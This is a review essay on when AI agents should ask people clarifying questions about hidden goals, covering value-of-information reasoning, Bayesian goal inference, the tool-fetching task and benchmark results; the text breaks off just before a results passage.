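# When the person knows the goal and the agent must ask for it

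## What the person knows, what the agent lacks, and why the agent has to ask

People increasingly hand tasks to AI agents, which are programs or robots that plan and carry out a series of actions with little supervision. The person usually knows what would count as a good result. The agent has only the instruction, what it can observe, and anything else the person tells it. Researchers call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one partner has information the other needs but lacks. The agent can often get that information by asking, but each question takes some of the person's time and attention.

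*A Penny for Your Thoughts* (Mirsky, Macke and colleagues, 2020) introduced the tool-fetching task, which reduces the problem to a small grid. A worker walks towards one of several workstations. Each station needs a different tool, and only a second agent, the fetcher, can pick tools up, one at a time. The job ends when both stand at the right station and the fetcher holds the right tool. Only the worker knows which station it is heading for. On any turn the fetcher may ask a question instead of moving, for example whether the station is one of a given few. The worker must then answer truthfully at once instead of moving, so both lose a move. Mirsky and colleagues had in mind a hospital robot that brings tools to a physician who would rather not talk to it but will answer an occasional question. In their experiments the worker is a program, so the task is a better guide to the structure of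 the problem than to how people behave.

### Hidden goals and beliefs

The worker's station is a hidden goal. The person knows what they want from the task, but the agent does not observe it. *NOPA* (2023), which presents a method for robot helpers in the home, formally separates the state of the world from the goal. Both partners see the state, such as where the objects are, but the helper has only clues to the person's goal.

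The helper uses those clues to form a belief, which gives a probability to each goal the person might have. In *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamworks*, Macke, Mirsky and Stone (2021) ran the tool-fetching task with 50 stations and five toolboxes. Their fetcher assumes that the worker always takes a shortest route. When the worker makes a move that fits no shortest route to some station, the fetcher sets that station's probability to zero and rescales the others to sum to one. For example, if four stations each start at 1/4 and the worker steps east, which fits a shortest route to only two of them, those two rise to 1/2 each.

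People wander and change direction, so outside a simulation it would be rash to rule out a goal after one odd step. Bayes' rule is the more general method, and it makes a goal more probable the better that goal predicts the observed behaviour. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes an assistant that infers the person's goal from both their actions and their instructions. The design excludes the assistant's own behaviour from the evidence, because an assistant that had been idle so far might otherwise infer that the person is pursuing a goal that needs no help.

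A software agent's main clue to what the person wants is an instruction, which is often an underspecified request, meaning one that leaves out something needed to do the task as the person wants. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the example of "book a flight to London", which leaves open the budget, the departure time and the tolerance for layovers. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) point out in *Implicit Intelligence* that people rely on shared context when they talk and expect the listener to fill in the rest, so such a request isn't careless. When the agent can't fill in what is missing, it can ask the person a clarifying question, which is one meant to reveal part of the hidden goal.

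### Why skill does not make up for a missing goal

If the fetcher knew the station, the two partners would only have to coordinate their actions by taking sensible routes, arriving at about the same time, and keeping out of each other's way. Practice can solve these problems. A missing goal is different, because the same action is right under one goal and wrong under another.

The cooking game Overcooked, a common test of teamwork between AI agents, has versions with and without a secret about what to cook. In the original, there is no secret and both players see the whole kitchen. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained agents in separate runs and then paired agents from different runs. In one kitchen, the average score fell from 199 with a familiar partner to 138 with a stranger, mostly because strangers moved a little differently and left the agents in positions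 they had never practised. After training from a wider range of starting positions, strangers in that kitchen scored 193, against 200 for familiar pairs. In a larger kitchen, the same training cut the gap from 104 points to 44.

Gessler and colleagues then built kitchens in which only one player can see the recipe. In one kitchen, where the other player has to prepare the dish, familiar pairs scored 156 points after the wider practice and strangers scored minus 17. Familiar pairs had invented private signals, such as leaving an ingredient on a particular counter, that strangers could not read. Strangers did much better in a kitchen where the informed player reveals the recipe through the ingredients it puts in the pot, scoring 112 points to the familiar pairs' 170. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses that same kitchen to test whether agents can pick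 up such cues. No people took part, and the new kitchens also differ from the old ones in layout and in how far the players can see, so the scores do not isolate the effect of the hidden recipe. They fit the simple account that practice fixes clumsiness but does not help a player who doesn't know the goal.

A little arithmetic shows why. Say the fetcher has reached the toolbox and its belief is split evenly between two stations. Whichever tool it takes, it has an even chance of being right, however well it plans its route. *NOPA* expresses the helper's expected reward as

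expected reward = (probability, under the belief, that the resulting state satisfies the goal) − (cost of the action)

A more skilled helper can reach more states with less effort. But if it considers two goals equally likely and no single state satisfies both, its probability of satisfying the person's goal cannot exceed 1/2 until its belief changes. If it believes one goal is 90% likely and the other 10%, the maximum is 0.9, and it might reasonably act without asking.

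### Who holds the missing information

An agent does not need to ask about every missing detail. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone user who tells an agent to book "my usual restaurant for tomorrow". The restaurant's name is in the user's past reservations, so asking for it wastes the user's time. The agent does have to ask for the hour and the party size, which are specific to this booking and not in any record. The benchmark has 130 phone tasks built around one invented user with 3,051 past events, and it labels each omitted detail as something the agent can infer from the history or something only the user can supply. In some tasks the history can mislead because a habit has changed, as with a traveller who mostly booked window seats over the years but has lately chosen the aisle.

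*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who wants a later flight. One agent asks the customer for a ticket number it could have looked up. Another looks up the reservation and the available flights but never asks what "later" means, and books the wrong flight. Li and colleagues classified 19,022 events from τ-bench, a test in which agents do customer-service work, by where the missing information lay. In 89.1% it lay in the world, in things like records and company policy, and in 10.9% it lay with the user. An agent that asked the user about every doubt in these tasks would therefore mostly be asking for information that lay elsewhere. The split would surely be different for an agent helping to choose a birthday present, since customer service relies so heavily on databases.

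Li and colleagues also propose a way to tell the cases apart. The agent writes down several readings of what the user might want and estimates its next action under each. Its total uncertainty about the next action then splits into two parts:

H(a) = I(a; G) + H(a | G)

Here a is the next action, G is the user's goal as the agent reads it, and H is entropy, which measures how widely the probabilities spread. I(a; G) measures how much the readings differ on what to do. If it is high, the agent should ask. H(a | G) measures the uncertainty about the action that remains once a reading is fixed. If only that is high, the agent should look something up. For example, a fetcher that can't tell whether the user means station 2 or station 5 should ask. If it is sure of station 2 but doesn't know which toolbox holds the tool, it can open the boxes. The agent settles the goal first, because what it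 needs to look up may depend on the goal. The method can fail because the readings come from the model itself. A model that misreads the request the same way every time will find no difference between readings and won't ask.

Sometimes neither the person nor the agent has the information yet. A traveller may realise that they want checked luggage only when the agent shows them a fare that includes it. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark of shopping and travel tasks, calls these triggered preferences. Direct questions cannot elicit them because the person has nothing to report. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, make the same point with hiking boots. A buyer who has never heard of lug depth, a feature of the sole that affects which terrain is safe, cannot say how much of it they want. They also asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, and all of them wanted examples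 or an explanation for at least one feature before answering. The tool-fetching task omits this difficulty because its worker always knows where it is going.

Omissions can also be sorted by what the instruction leaves out. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) identified four kinds of omission by examining how agents failed on 33 simulated office tasks. They then built tests of long tasks by deleting pieces of these kinds from complete instructions.

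| Omission | Example | What the agent cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Write the summary." | What to summarise, for whom, at what length |
| Constraint | "Book a reasonable flight." | The budget |
| Input | "Use the latest dataset." | Which dataset, and where it is |
| Context | "Send the report to the team." | Which team, and whether by email or chat |

In this table, "goal" means only the thing to be delivered, whereas the hidden goal can include details from every row. The kind of detail that is missing also doesn't determine whom or what the agent should consult. The agent may be able to find the latest dataset by listing a folder, but a reasonable price for a flight depends on what this traveller thinks is reasonable.

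### Why the first move usually falls to the agent

One reason a person may not volunteer information the agent needs is that they cannot see what the agent already believes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) studies assistance games, formal models in which a person and a helper share one reward that only the person knows. In these games, the person's best strategy depends on the goal, the situation and the robot's current belief. Calling out "station 4" helps if the fetcher is still guessing but is unnecessary if it has already worked out the answer, and a worker across the room may not be able to tell which. Mirsky and colleagues assume in their task that the worker is unaware of the fetcher's plans and costs. Users of language-model agents have a similar problem. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024) note that these agents are hard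 to understand accurately because they take on a wide range of tasks with uneven competence and can behave differently when given the same input twice.

The agent is also the one that knows which choice its next step depends on. The fetcher can set off without knowing which station is meant if the tools for stations 2 and 5 are in the same toolbox, but it has to know first if they are in opposite corners. The worker would notice this difference only by following the fetcher's route planning. In an everyday example from Bansal and colleagues, a user asks a research assistant for the top papers by "Peter Clark". The user has one Peter Clark in mind and no reason to expect confusion, but an agent that has run the search can see several. The agent has to notice the ambiguity, whether it then asks the user or settles the matter from context, for example by choosing the Peter Clark the user has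 cited before. In complex work, Pu and colleagues observe, users may not know which details the task requires.

It would be convenient if a sufficiently capable agent could reason its way to the answer. Bayes' rule shows where that stops. For two candidate goals and a body of evidence e,

P(g₁ | e) / P(g₂ | e) = [P(e | g₁) / P(e | g₂)] × [P(g₁) / P(g₂)]

If the worker would have taken exactly the same steps towards either station, the first fraction on the right equals 1 and the odds don't change. A cleverer fetcher computes the same odds faster. Dong and colleagues make the same point about language models, saying that no amount of capability will settle the details of the London flight without outside input. This is correct as a claim about evidence but a little too strong in practice, because a better model starts from better prior odds and learns more from past bookings, and sometimes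 a good guess is all the task needs. Ning and colleagues chose many of their ask-only answers to differ from the app's default setting so that guessing would rarely work, but guessing often works better in ordinary life.

*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a user who asked an agent to add a company's stock to a watchlist without naming the company. The agent guessed Apple and added it. When the user then specified Zeta Corp, the agent added that too but left Apple on the list.

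The person can also speak first. A worker can shout the station number on setting out, and plenty of people would. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) treats volunteering and asking as separate channels, and has pairs of language-model agents play a game with one, both or neither open. Many other tests deliberately prevent volunteering. They use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person and holds the withheld information, and Ning and colleagues instruct theirs to answer only what the agent asks. This fairly tests whether the agent notices a gap, but it makes the agent's initiative look more necessary than it would be with a talkative human partner. But volunteering has limits, because a person who does not know what the agent lacks must either guess which details to mention or spend time and attention reciting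 them all.

Agents already respond to such gaps in different ways. *AgentHabit* (2026), a classification of how agents behave on everyday tasks, distinguishes agents that ask and wait, agents that ask while carrying on, and agents that proceed on an assumption, whether or not they state it. There are four competing views on what agents should do. The first is that the agent should ask whenever the value of information (how much better it expects to do with an answer than without it) exceeds the interruption cost (the time, attention, performance or goodwill lost by asking the person). The second is that it should watch first and save its questions for the zone of querying, the steps at which the goal is still unclear and the agent's best action depends on it. The third is that it should rely on the person to teach as well as answer, so that it gets much of the information without asking.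 The fourth is that it should act on a sensible assumption and let the person correct it. The choice between them depends largely on facts: how high the interruption cost is, whether agents notice what they are missing, whether training improves their questions, when in a task a question helps most, and how often the person has an answer.

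## The case for asking when the answer is worth more than the interruption

Supporters of this view hold that the agent should ask a question only when the answer is worth more than the interruption. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and is decades older than language models.

### What an answer is worth

Ronald Howard, a decision theorist at Stanford, set out the reasoning in his 1966 article "Information Value Theory", reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Howard imagined a clairvoyant who offers to reveal an unknown quantity for a fee. A company should pay at most the difference between the profit it expects with that information and the profit it expects without it. Ordinary sources can be wrong, so they are worth at most this much.

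For an agent that can put a question q to a person, the same difference is

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) · max_a EU(a | b_y) − max_a EU(a | b)

Here b is the agent's current belief, y is a possible answer, and b_y is the belief the agent would hold after hearing y. EU(a | b) is the expected utility of action a, which averages how good the result would be under each possible goal, weighted by that goal's probability. The value of a question is the expected utility of the best action after the answer, minus the expected utility of the best action now. The agent asks the question when this value is greater than c, the utility lost by asking.

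Suppose that in the tool-fetching task, only stations A and B are still possible. The right tool earns 10 points, the wrong one earns 0, and asking a question deducts 1.5. If the fetcher gives A a probability of 0.6, its best action without asking is to take A's tool, with an expected utility of 6. A true answer would raise that to 10, so the answer is worth 4 points and the fetcher should ask. If it gives A a probability of 0.9, taking A's tool already has an expected utility of 9. The answer is then worth 1 point, which is less than the deduction, so the fetcher should act without asking. Asking is the better choice when the probability of the more likely station is below 0.85.

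In a noisy room, the answers the fetcher hears might be right only 80% of the time. If it starts with a 0.6 probability that the worker wants A, it will hear "A" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. By Bayes' rule, the probability of A is then 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86. It will hear "B" with probability 0.44, and the probability of B is then 0.32/0.44, or about 0.73. Taking whichever tool it hears is worth 8 points on average, so the answer is worth 2 points, just enough to justify the interruption. If the fetcher starts at 0.9, hearing "B" only lowers the probability of A to 0.69. The answer is then worth nothing, because the fetcher would take A's tool whatever it heard.

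| Belief in A | Answers | Acting now | Acting after the answer | Value of the answer | At a cost of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Always right | 6 | 10 | 4 | Ask |
| 0.9 | Always right | 9 | 10 | 1 | Act |
| 0.6 | Right 80% of the time | 6 | 8 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.9 | Right 80% of the time | 9 | 9 | 0 | Act |

In this small case, the fetcher gains by asking only if the answers are more reliable than its own best guess. If the answers are right with probability r and its best guess is right with probability p, an answer is worth 10 × (r − p) when r is larger than p, and nothing otherwise.

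The value of an answer is never negative, because an agent can always ignore what it hears. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for an agent that updates its belief by Bayes' rule and has the same actions available before and after the answer. Such an agent therefore has no reason to avoid a question except the burden of asking it.

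### Acting, asking or leaving the person alone

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied decision theory to office software. Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, described LookOut, a program that worked on top of Outlook's email and calendar. When a user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Horvitz's team initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. After estimating this probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

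Each option has one utility if the user wants the service and another if they don't. With p as the probability that they want it,

EU(option) = p · u(option, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(option, not wanted)

Suppose that filling in an appointment scores 1 if the user wanted it and 0 if not, and that doing nothing scores the reverse. Asking scores 0.8 either way, since it is a small nuisance but rarely a disaster. If p is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the program should do nothing when p is below 0.2, ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and act when p is above 0.8. If the user is busy, so that asking scores only 0.6 when they don't want the appointment, the program should ask only when p is between about 0.33 and 0.75. These numbers are illustrative, but the two thresholds are the core of Horvitz's proposal. Once someone has set the utilities, the program only has to compare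 p with them.

The utilities for asking combine the benefit of an answer and the nuisance of the question in a single number. A designer can set these by hand when the only question is "Shall I schedule this?" But an agent helping with a trip could ask about dates, budget, airline, luggage and much else, and nobody could set a utility for every question in every situation. Howard's approach avoids this by working out the benefit of each question from what the agent would do after each answer. Horvitz also reports no test of whether LookOut's thresholds served users better than others would have, so the paper is stronger evidence that the approach is workable than that it is the best one.

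### Making the calculation with a language model

Dong and colleagues use a language model to estimate each term of the formula during the conversation, with no extra training. Their method has six steps:

1. The agent starts from a list of things the person might want or have, such as 15 possible illnesses, and prompts the model for a probability for each.
2. The model writes a few candidate questions with a fixed set of answers, usually yes and no.
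3. For each item on the list, the model predicts how the person would answer if that item were the true one. Weighting the predictions by the current belief gives the probability of each answer.
4. For each possible answer, the agent adds the question and the imagined answer to the conversation and prompts the model for a new set of probabilities.
5. The agent finds the best action under each new set and averages the expected utilities over the answers. It then subtracts the expected utility of the best action now and the cost of the question.
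6. If the best question comes out above zero, the agent asks it and starts again with the real answer. Otherwise it acts.

The researchers tested the method in four domains with two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In Twenty Questions, the agent must identify one of 100 animals and scores 1 for a correct guess. In medical diagnosis, it must identify one of 15 conditions, using material from real conversations between doctors and patients, and scores 10 for a correct answer. In flight recommendation, it sees a traveller's choices in five earlier rounds and predicts which of three new flights the traveller will prefer. In online shopping, the researchers removed details from requests, leaving ones such as "buy a t-shirt", and had GPT-4o score each purchase from 0 to 1.

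Dong and colleagues compared the value-of-information method with four simpler policies: never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, telling the model to ask when it isn't confident enough to act, and asking until the model's stated confidence passes a threshold. They tried several thresholds and numbers of questions for each task, and by their count the method matched or beat the best setting in 18 of 20 conditions.

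They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with different costs per question on a mixture of the animal game and medical diagnosis. The scores below appear to be totals over ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum would be 20.

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 | +0.34 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 | +0.84 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 | +1.36 |
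| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 | −0.90 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 | −0.96 |

The paper's abstract attributes its headline gain of 1.36 points to "high-cost settings", but the gain comes from the middle of the cost range, and the method lost at the two highest costs. The paper's full results also show a much smaller lead for the same model, games and cost of 0.05, with 4.05 points against 3.79. GPT-4.1 had a larger lead there, with 9.07 against 8.30. The advantage disappeared in online shopping, where at a cost of 0.05 GPT-4.1 scored 0.52 with the method and 0.54 when it never asked. The results make a decent case that the method saves designers from tuning a threshold for each task, but they don't show that it reliably beats a well-tuned one.

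Unlike a fixed confidence threshold, the value of information rises with the stakes, and a pair of conversations shows why this matters. Each question carried a penalty of 0.05. The value-of-information agent stopped when another question was worth no more than that penalty, while the threshold agent kept asking until the model was 90% confident. In the animal game, the value-of-information agent stopped after eight questions with the correct answer, an alpaca, although its confidence was only 55%. The threshold agent would have continued to question 17. In the medical case, the model was 90% confident of irritable bowel syndrome after nine questions, which was enough for the threshold agent to stop, but the diagnosis was wrong. With 10 points at stake, the value-of-information agent asked four more questions and changed its diagnosis to constipation.

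Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a larger reduction in questions in a simulated kitchen, where an agent prepares meals for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without example users to learn from, their value-of-information agent satisfied about half of the preferences, almost the same share as an agent that always asked, with an eleventh as many questions. The user was also simulated, so the tests did not measure human effort.

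### Why reducing uncertainty is not enough

Many systems choose questions by information gain, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the agent's belief:

IG(q) = H(b) − Σ_y p(y | q, b) · H(b_y)

This measure needs no utilities, so it is easier to use. But it counts every reduction in uncertainty, whether or not the agent would do anything differently. Asking a traveller whether they prefer the aisle or the window could teach an agent a lot about them, but if only middle seats are left, it will book the same seat either way. Howard's 1966 article made this point about Claude Shannon's theory of information, the source of the entropy measure. The theory assigns the same amount of information to losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper if the two are equally probable.

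The two measures can conflict in the fetcher's example. With a belief of 0.9 and an answer that is always right, the information gain is 0.47 bits and the answer is worth 1 point. With a belief of 0.6 and answers that are right 80% of the time, the gain is only 0.27 bits, but the answer is worth 2 points. If asking deducts 1.5 points, a fetcher that asks whenever it expects to gain at least 0.4 bits would wrongly ask in the first case and wrongly stay silent in the second.

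Howard gave a more dramatic example, in which a company bids for a contract without knowing its own cost or the lowest rival bid. The cost is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the rival bid anywhere from 0 to 2. The company's best bid is 1.25, which gives an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost would raise the expected profit by 1/96, but learning the rival bid would raise it by 27/96. The two facts are close by the entropy measure, since narrowing down the rival bid to a given precision takes just one more yes-or-no question than narrowing down the cost. But a company that knows the rival bid can bid just under it whenever the contract looks profitable, whereas knowing its own cost only lets it adjust its bid a little.

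Information gain can still be the right measure for an agent whose whole job is to find out what the person wants, though most agents must then act on what they learn. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of the value of information, in which the agent's only reward is the logarithm of the probability it gives to the true goal.

They also compared the two criteria directly by building two versions of the same agent, one that maximised the expected quality of its final answer and one that maximised information gain. They penalised both equally for long messages. Each version had to answer ambiguous questions after consulting a simulated user. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the value-of-information version reached its best score of 0.55 out of 1 with 5.6 questions on average. The information-gain version asked up to 9 questions and stayed below 0.54.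 With the newer GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain version again came close in quality but asked more questions.

The difference in quality is tiny. For comparison, agents that answered without asking anything scored roughly 0.50 to 0.56, and agents that had seen the correct answer scored about 0.62. The value-of-information version mainly stopped earlier. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues treated questions as free, it fell from first to second among the methods.

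Information gain has also proved useful as a training signal. In Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, a small separate model asks questions on behalf of an agent doing the customer-service tasks of τ-bench. The agent works by calling tools, such as a function that changes an order, and a call can fail if the user has left out a detail it needs. After each call, the small model reads the result and decides whether to ask the user something. During training, its reward for a question is

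reward = log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)

where P is the probability the small model gives to a written description of the user's true goal, adjusted for the length of the description. Not asking earns zero. Across five different agents, the average success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions and 0.3 extra steps per task.

The subtraction mattered. With one of the five agents, the success rate was 15.4% without questions and 17.8% with the trained model. When Deng and colleagues used only the first term as the reward, which rewarded the small model for what was already clear from the conversation, the success rate fell to 12.8%.

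Information gain probably works well here because the written goals consist largely of details the task needs, such as which item to exchange, so learning about the goal is nearly the same as learning what to do. But the reward doesn't account for the demand on the user's attention, so any informative question scores higher than asking nothing. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a practical agent would also have to judge whether a question's expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user.

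### Where the numbers come from

The obvious objection is that the calculation needs probabilities for the person's goals, a utility for each result and a penalty for interrupting the person, and in ordinary work nobody supplies any of them. A traveller who wants a flight to London doesn't say how much worse a layover would be than answering a question. Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free, but they chose the rewards of 1 and 10 and the penalty for each question themselves. They use the same penalty for every question, and they concede that modelling the person's real mental effort is an open problem.

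Horvitz answered part of this in 1999. An agent doesn't have to calculate anything explicitly, because designers or users can set the thresholds directly, and any threshold implies some set of utilities. For example, if the right tool is worth 10 points, a fetcher that asks unless it is 85% sure is treating each question as a penalty of 1.5 points. If the right tool is worth 100 and the threshold stays the same, the implied penalty rises to 15, even though the interruption takes no longer. Setting a threshold directly may therefore give the agent utilities that its designer would reject on seeing them.

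People can also express the burden of an interruption in more natural terms. LookOut came with default utilities, and users could change either the utilities or the two thresholds. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume that users say how many words they are willing to read and write per message. A message within that limit carries no penalty, and the penalty then rises steadily to 1 at twice the limit. Whatever the unit, a common measure of burden would also help rank questions from several agents that share one person.

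Rough estimates are often good enough. When the fetcher's belief is 0.6 and the worker's answers are reliable, the fetcher should ask if the penalty for interrupting is below 4, so it doesn't need to know whether the penalty is 1 or 3. If the answer's value is close to the penalty, the agent may well choose wrongly, but it loses little because asking and acting are almost equally good.

This reply is fairly convincing for prices but much less so for probabilities. Suppose the fetcher gives A a 95% probability when, on the same evidence, A is right only 60% of the time. It calculates that an answer is worth 0.5, when it is really worth 4, and doesn't ask. The decision isn't close, and nothing in the calculation reveals the mistake. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities matched reality reasonably well in the animal game but less well in medical diagnosis, where the stakes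 were ten times higher.

Their results at high costs point to the opposite error, expecting too much from questions. If the probabilities are correct, an agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost should do at least as well on average as one that never asks. At a cost of 0.20, their agent scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0, so its estimates of the gain must have been too high. A value-of-information rule also performed weakly in a later comparison.

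An agent that looks only one question ahead can undervalue questions that help only in combination. With 100 equally likely animals, one yes-or-no answer raises the chance of a correct guess from 1% to 2% at best, which is worth 0.01 if a correct guess is worth 1. If each question carries a penalty of 0.05, the agent should ask nothing. Yet seven questions that each halve the list would identify the animal for a total penalty of 0.35. In the alpaca game, Dong and colleagues' agent did ask, because it valued the question "Is the animal a mammal?" at 0.26. No correct calculation that starts from equal probabilities gives that figure. One likely reason is that the agent gets its new probabilities by prompting the model again instead of using Bayes' rule, so an imagined answer can make it too confident. In this game, that overconfidence happened to offset the error from looking only one question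 ahead. Planning several questions ahead would remove the need for this luck, but the number of possible conversations multiplies with each question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, whose method also looks one step ahead, leave an efficient way of planning further to future work.

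## The case for watching first and asking only if the goal stays unclear

An agent that works alongside a person can often infer the goal from the person's actions, without asking. For example, when a worker turns left at a junction, an agent fetching items for the worker can infer that they are probably not heading to a station on the right. On this view, an agent should ask only if the person's behaviour won't reveal the goal in time. The agent still weighs the benefits of asking against the drawbacks, but an answer is worth less if the agent would soon have learned the goal anyway.

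The most detailed version comes from research on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent must cooperate with a partner it has never trained or planned with. Mirsky and colleagues worked out when a question can help in the tool-fetching task, and Macke and colleagues extended the method to choose what to ask. Both groups assume, as before, that the worker takes a shortest route, ignores the fetcher's plans and answers truthfully, and that each question takes up a step for both partners. They also assume that the fetcher never mishears and only it can start an exchange, that both partners see the whole grid, that nothing in the grid changes by chance, and that the task happens only once.

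The case for watching first depends mostly on the assumption that the worker takes the shortest route, which makes every step evidence about the goal. Treating a question as equivalent to one step is a convenient choice, and members of the same group later studied how much robots' questions burden real people.

### When a question can help

When the worker might be heading for either of two stations, the zone of information covers the steps at which its route could still fit both. The zone starts at the worker's first step and lasts for the longest stretch that shortest routes to the two stations can share. After that, the worker has revealed which station it wants, so asking would tell the agent nothing new.

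The zone of branching covers the steps at which the fetcher's best action may depend on which station is right. Before it begins, the fetcher can make the same moves for any station. The zone of querying is the overlap of the two zones, and a question can be worth asking only there.

Macke and colleagues illustrate this on an 8 × 8 grid. Two agents have to cover two goals, so the helper must go to whichever goal its teammate doesn't choose. The goals are in the last column, at (8, 2) and (8, 6), and the teammate starts at (4, 3). If its first four steps are all east, its goal stays unclear until the fifth, which must be north or south.

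A helper that starts at (5, 4) can take three steps east whatever its teammate is doing. It has to turn at step 4, so a question is worth asking only at steps 4 and 5. A helper that starts at (2, 4) can take six steps east, so its choice matters only from step 7. The teammate has already turned by then, so no question is worth asking.

| Helper starts at | Goal can stay unclear | Helper's choice matters | Zone of querying |
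|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4) | Up to step 5 | From step 4 | Steps 4 and 5 |
| (2, 4) | Up to step 5 | From step 7 | Empty |
| (8, 4) | Up to step 5 | From step 1 | Steps 1 to 5 |

Even when a question is worth asking, the agent may do better to wait before asking it. Mirsky and colleagues tested this in a small layout with three stations, where the fetcher needs six steps to reach the toolbox. Routes to stations 1 and 2 can overlap for nine steps, so a question about them can help from step 6 to step 9. They tested every shortest route, letting the fetcher ask for the goal once, at a fixed step, if it was still unsure. Asking at step 6 gave the lowest average cost. Earlier questions were sometimes wasted because the worker was about to reveal its station anyway, and later ones could leave the fetcher waiting at the toolbox. If the worker wanted station 3, asking never helped, because its route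 always became distinct before the fetcher had to choose a tool.

The next experiment used 100 random layouts on a larger grid with 400 stations. With each question, the fetcher asked whether the goal was in a given half of the stations still possible. A fetcher that waited for the zone of querying, and then asked until it was certain, needed 3.65 extra steps compared with a perfectly informed one, whose plans averaged 65 steps. The strategies that ignored the zones included never asking, asking from the start, and starting to ask at a random step. The best of them needed 7.25 extra steps.

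The advantage of watching first depends heavily on limiting the fetcher to yes-or-no questions. Narrowing 400 stations to one by halving takes eight or nine questions, so every station the fetcher rules out by watching helps reduce that number. Mirsky and colleagues left out the question "What is your goal?" because it would always have taken exactly one step. If the worker can reply "station 212", asking early does almost no harm, because waiting could save at most one step. With human partners, the case for watching first therefore depends more on the burden of being interrupted than on the steps lost.

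### How soon the goal is likely to become clear

The zones describe the worst case, which may be rare. If the teammate at (4, 3) picks at random among the shortest routes, only one in five routes to the northern goal begins with four steps east, and only one in 35 to the southern goal does. If the two goals are equally likely, the helper at (5, 4) will still be unsure of the goal at step 4 about a quarter of the time.

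Macke and colleagues therefore replaced the worst case with an average, the expected divergence point. Suppose the teammate is really following policy π₂, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The expected divergence point is the average number of steps until it does something that policy π₁ would never do. It satisfies a recursive formula:

EDP(s, π₁ | π₂) = [1 − Σ π₂(s, a)] + Σ π₂(s, a) · Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) · [1 + EDP(s′, π₁ | π₂)]

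Here s is the current state, and the sums over a include only actions that π₁ might also take. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads to state s′. The first bracket is the probability that the next action reveals which policy the teammate is following, making the count one step. The rest covers actions that fit both policies. For each of these, the count is one step plus the average count from the next state.

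The grid shows how the recursion works. Suppose the teammate wants the northern goal at (8, 2), and the helper is waiting for a step that rules out the southern goal.

1. At (8, 3) the only sensible move is north, which settles the matter, so the value is 1.
2. At (7, 3) the teammate goes north half the time. Otherwise it goes east to (8, 3), so the value is 1 + 1/2 × 1 = 1.5.
3. At (6, 3) it goes east with probability 2/3, so the value is 1 + 2/3 × 1.5 = 2.
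4. The same calculation gives 2.5 at (5, 3) and 3 at (4, 3).

On average, then, the teammate reveals its goal on its third step rather than its fifth. If it wants the southern goal instead, the value at (4, 3) is 2, because that goal is further from the teammate's row and more of the shortest routes to it turn early.

The fetcher uses these averages to decide when to ask and what to ask. Before the task starts, it computes them for every pair of stations. At each step it checks whether the current step falls in the zone of querying for any two stations that are still possible. If not, it already knows a good move and makes it. Otherwise it looks for the most valuable question of the form "Is your station one of these?", where

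V(q) = E[extra steps] − Σ_r P(r) · E[extra steps | r]

and r is a possible reply. "Extra steps" means steps beyond those a fully informed fetcher would need. The fetcher estimates them from the number of steps at which it expects to be unsure what to do. It asks the best question if V(q) exceeds the question's cost.

For example, suppose four stations remain possible. The tools for stations 1 and 2 are in the left toolbox, and those for 3 and 4 are in the right one. The answer to "Is it 1 or 2?" settles which toolbox the fetcher should walk to, but the answer to "Is it 1 or 3?" doesn't. Both questions rule out two stations, so a fetcher that only counted eliminated stations would treat them as equal.

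Sometimes the fetcher should stay silent even inside the zone of querying. A fetcher at (8, 4) has to turn north or south immediately, so the worst-case rule favours asking. But if its teammate is very unlikely to start by walking east, the teammate's first move will probably reveal the goal. Asking would then take one step and save about one step of waiting.

### How the method compares with simpler rules

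Macke and colleagues compared the method with never asking and with three simpler rules on 100 random layouts. Under the first rule, the agent asked a random question once it was inside the zone of querying. Under the second, it weighed the probability of each station and the penalty for mentioning it. Under the third, it first settled which toolbox to visit. Each question carried a penalty of half a step plus an amount for each station it mentioned. When that amount was 0.1 steps, the penalty for asking about three stations was 0.8 steps.

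The results depended on the fee and on where the worker was likely to go:

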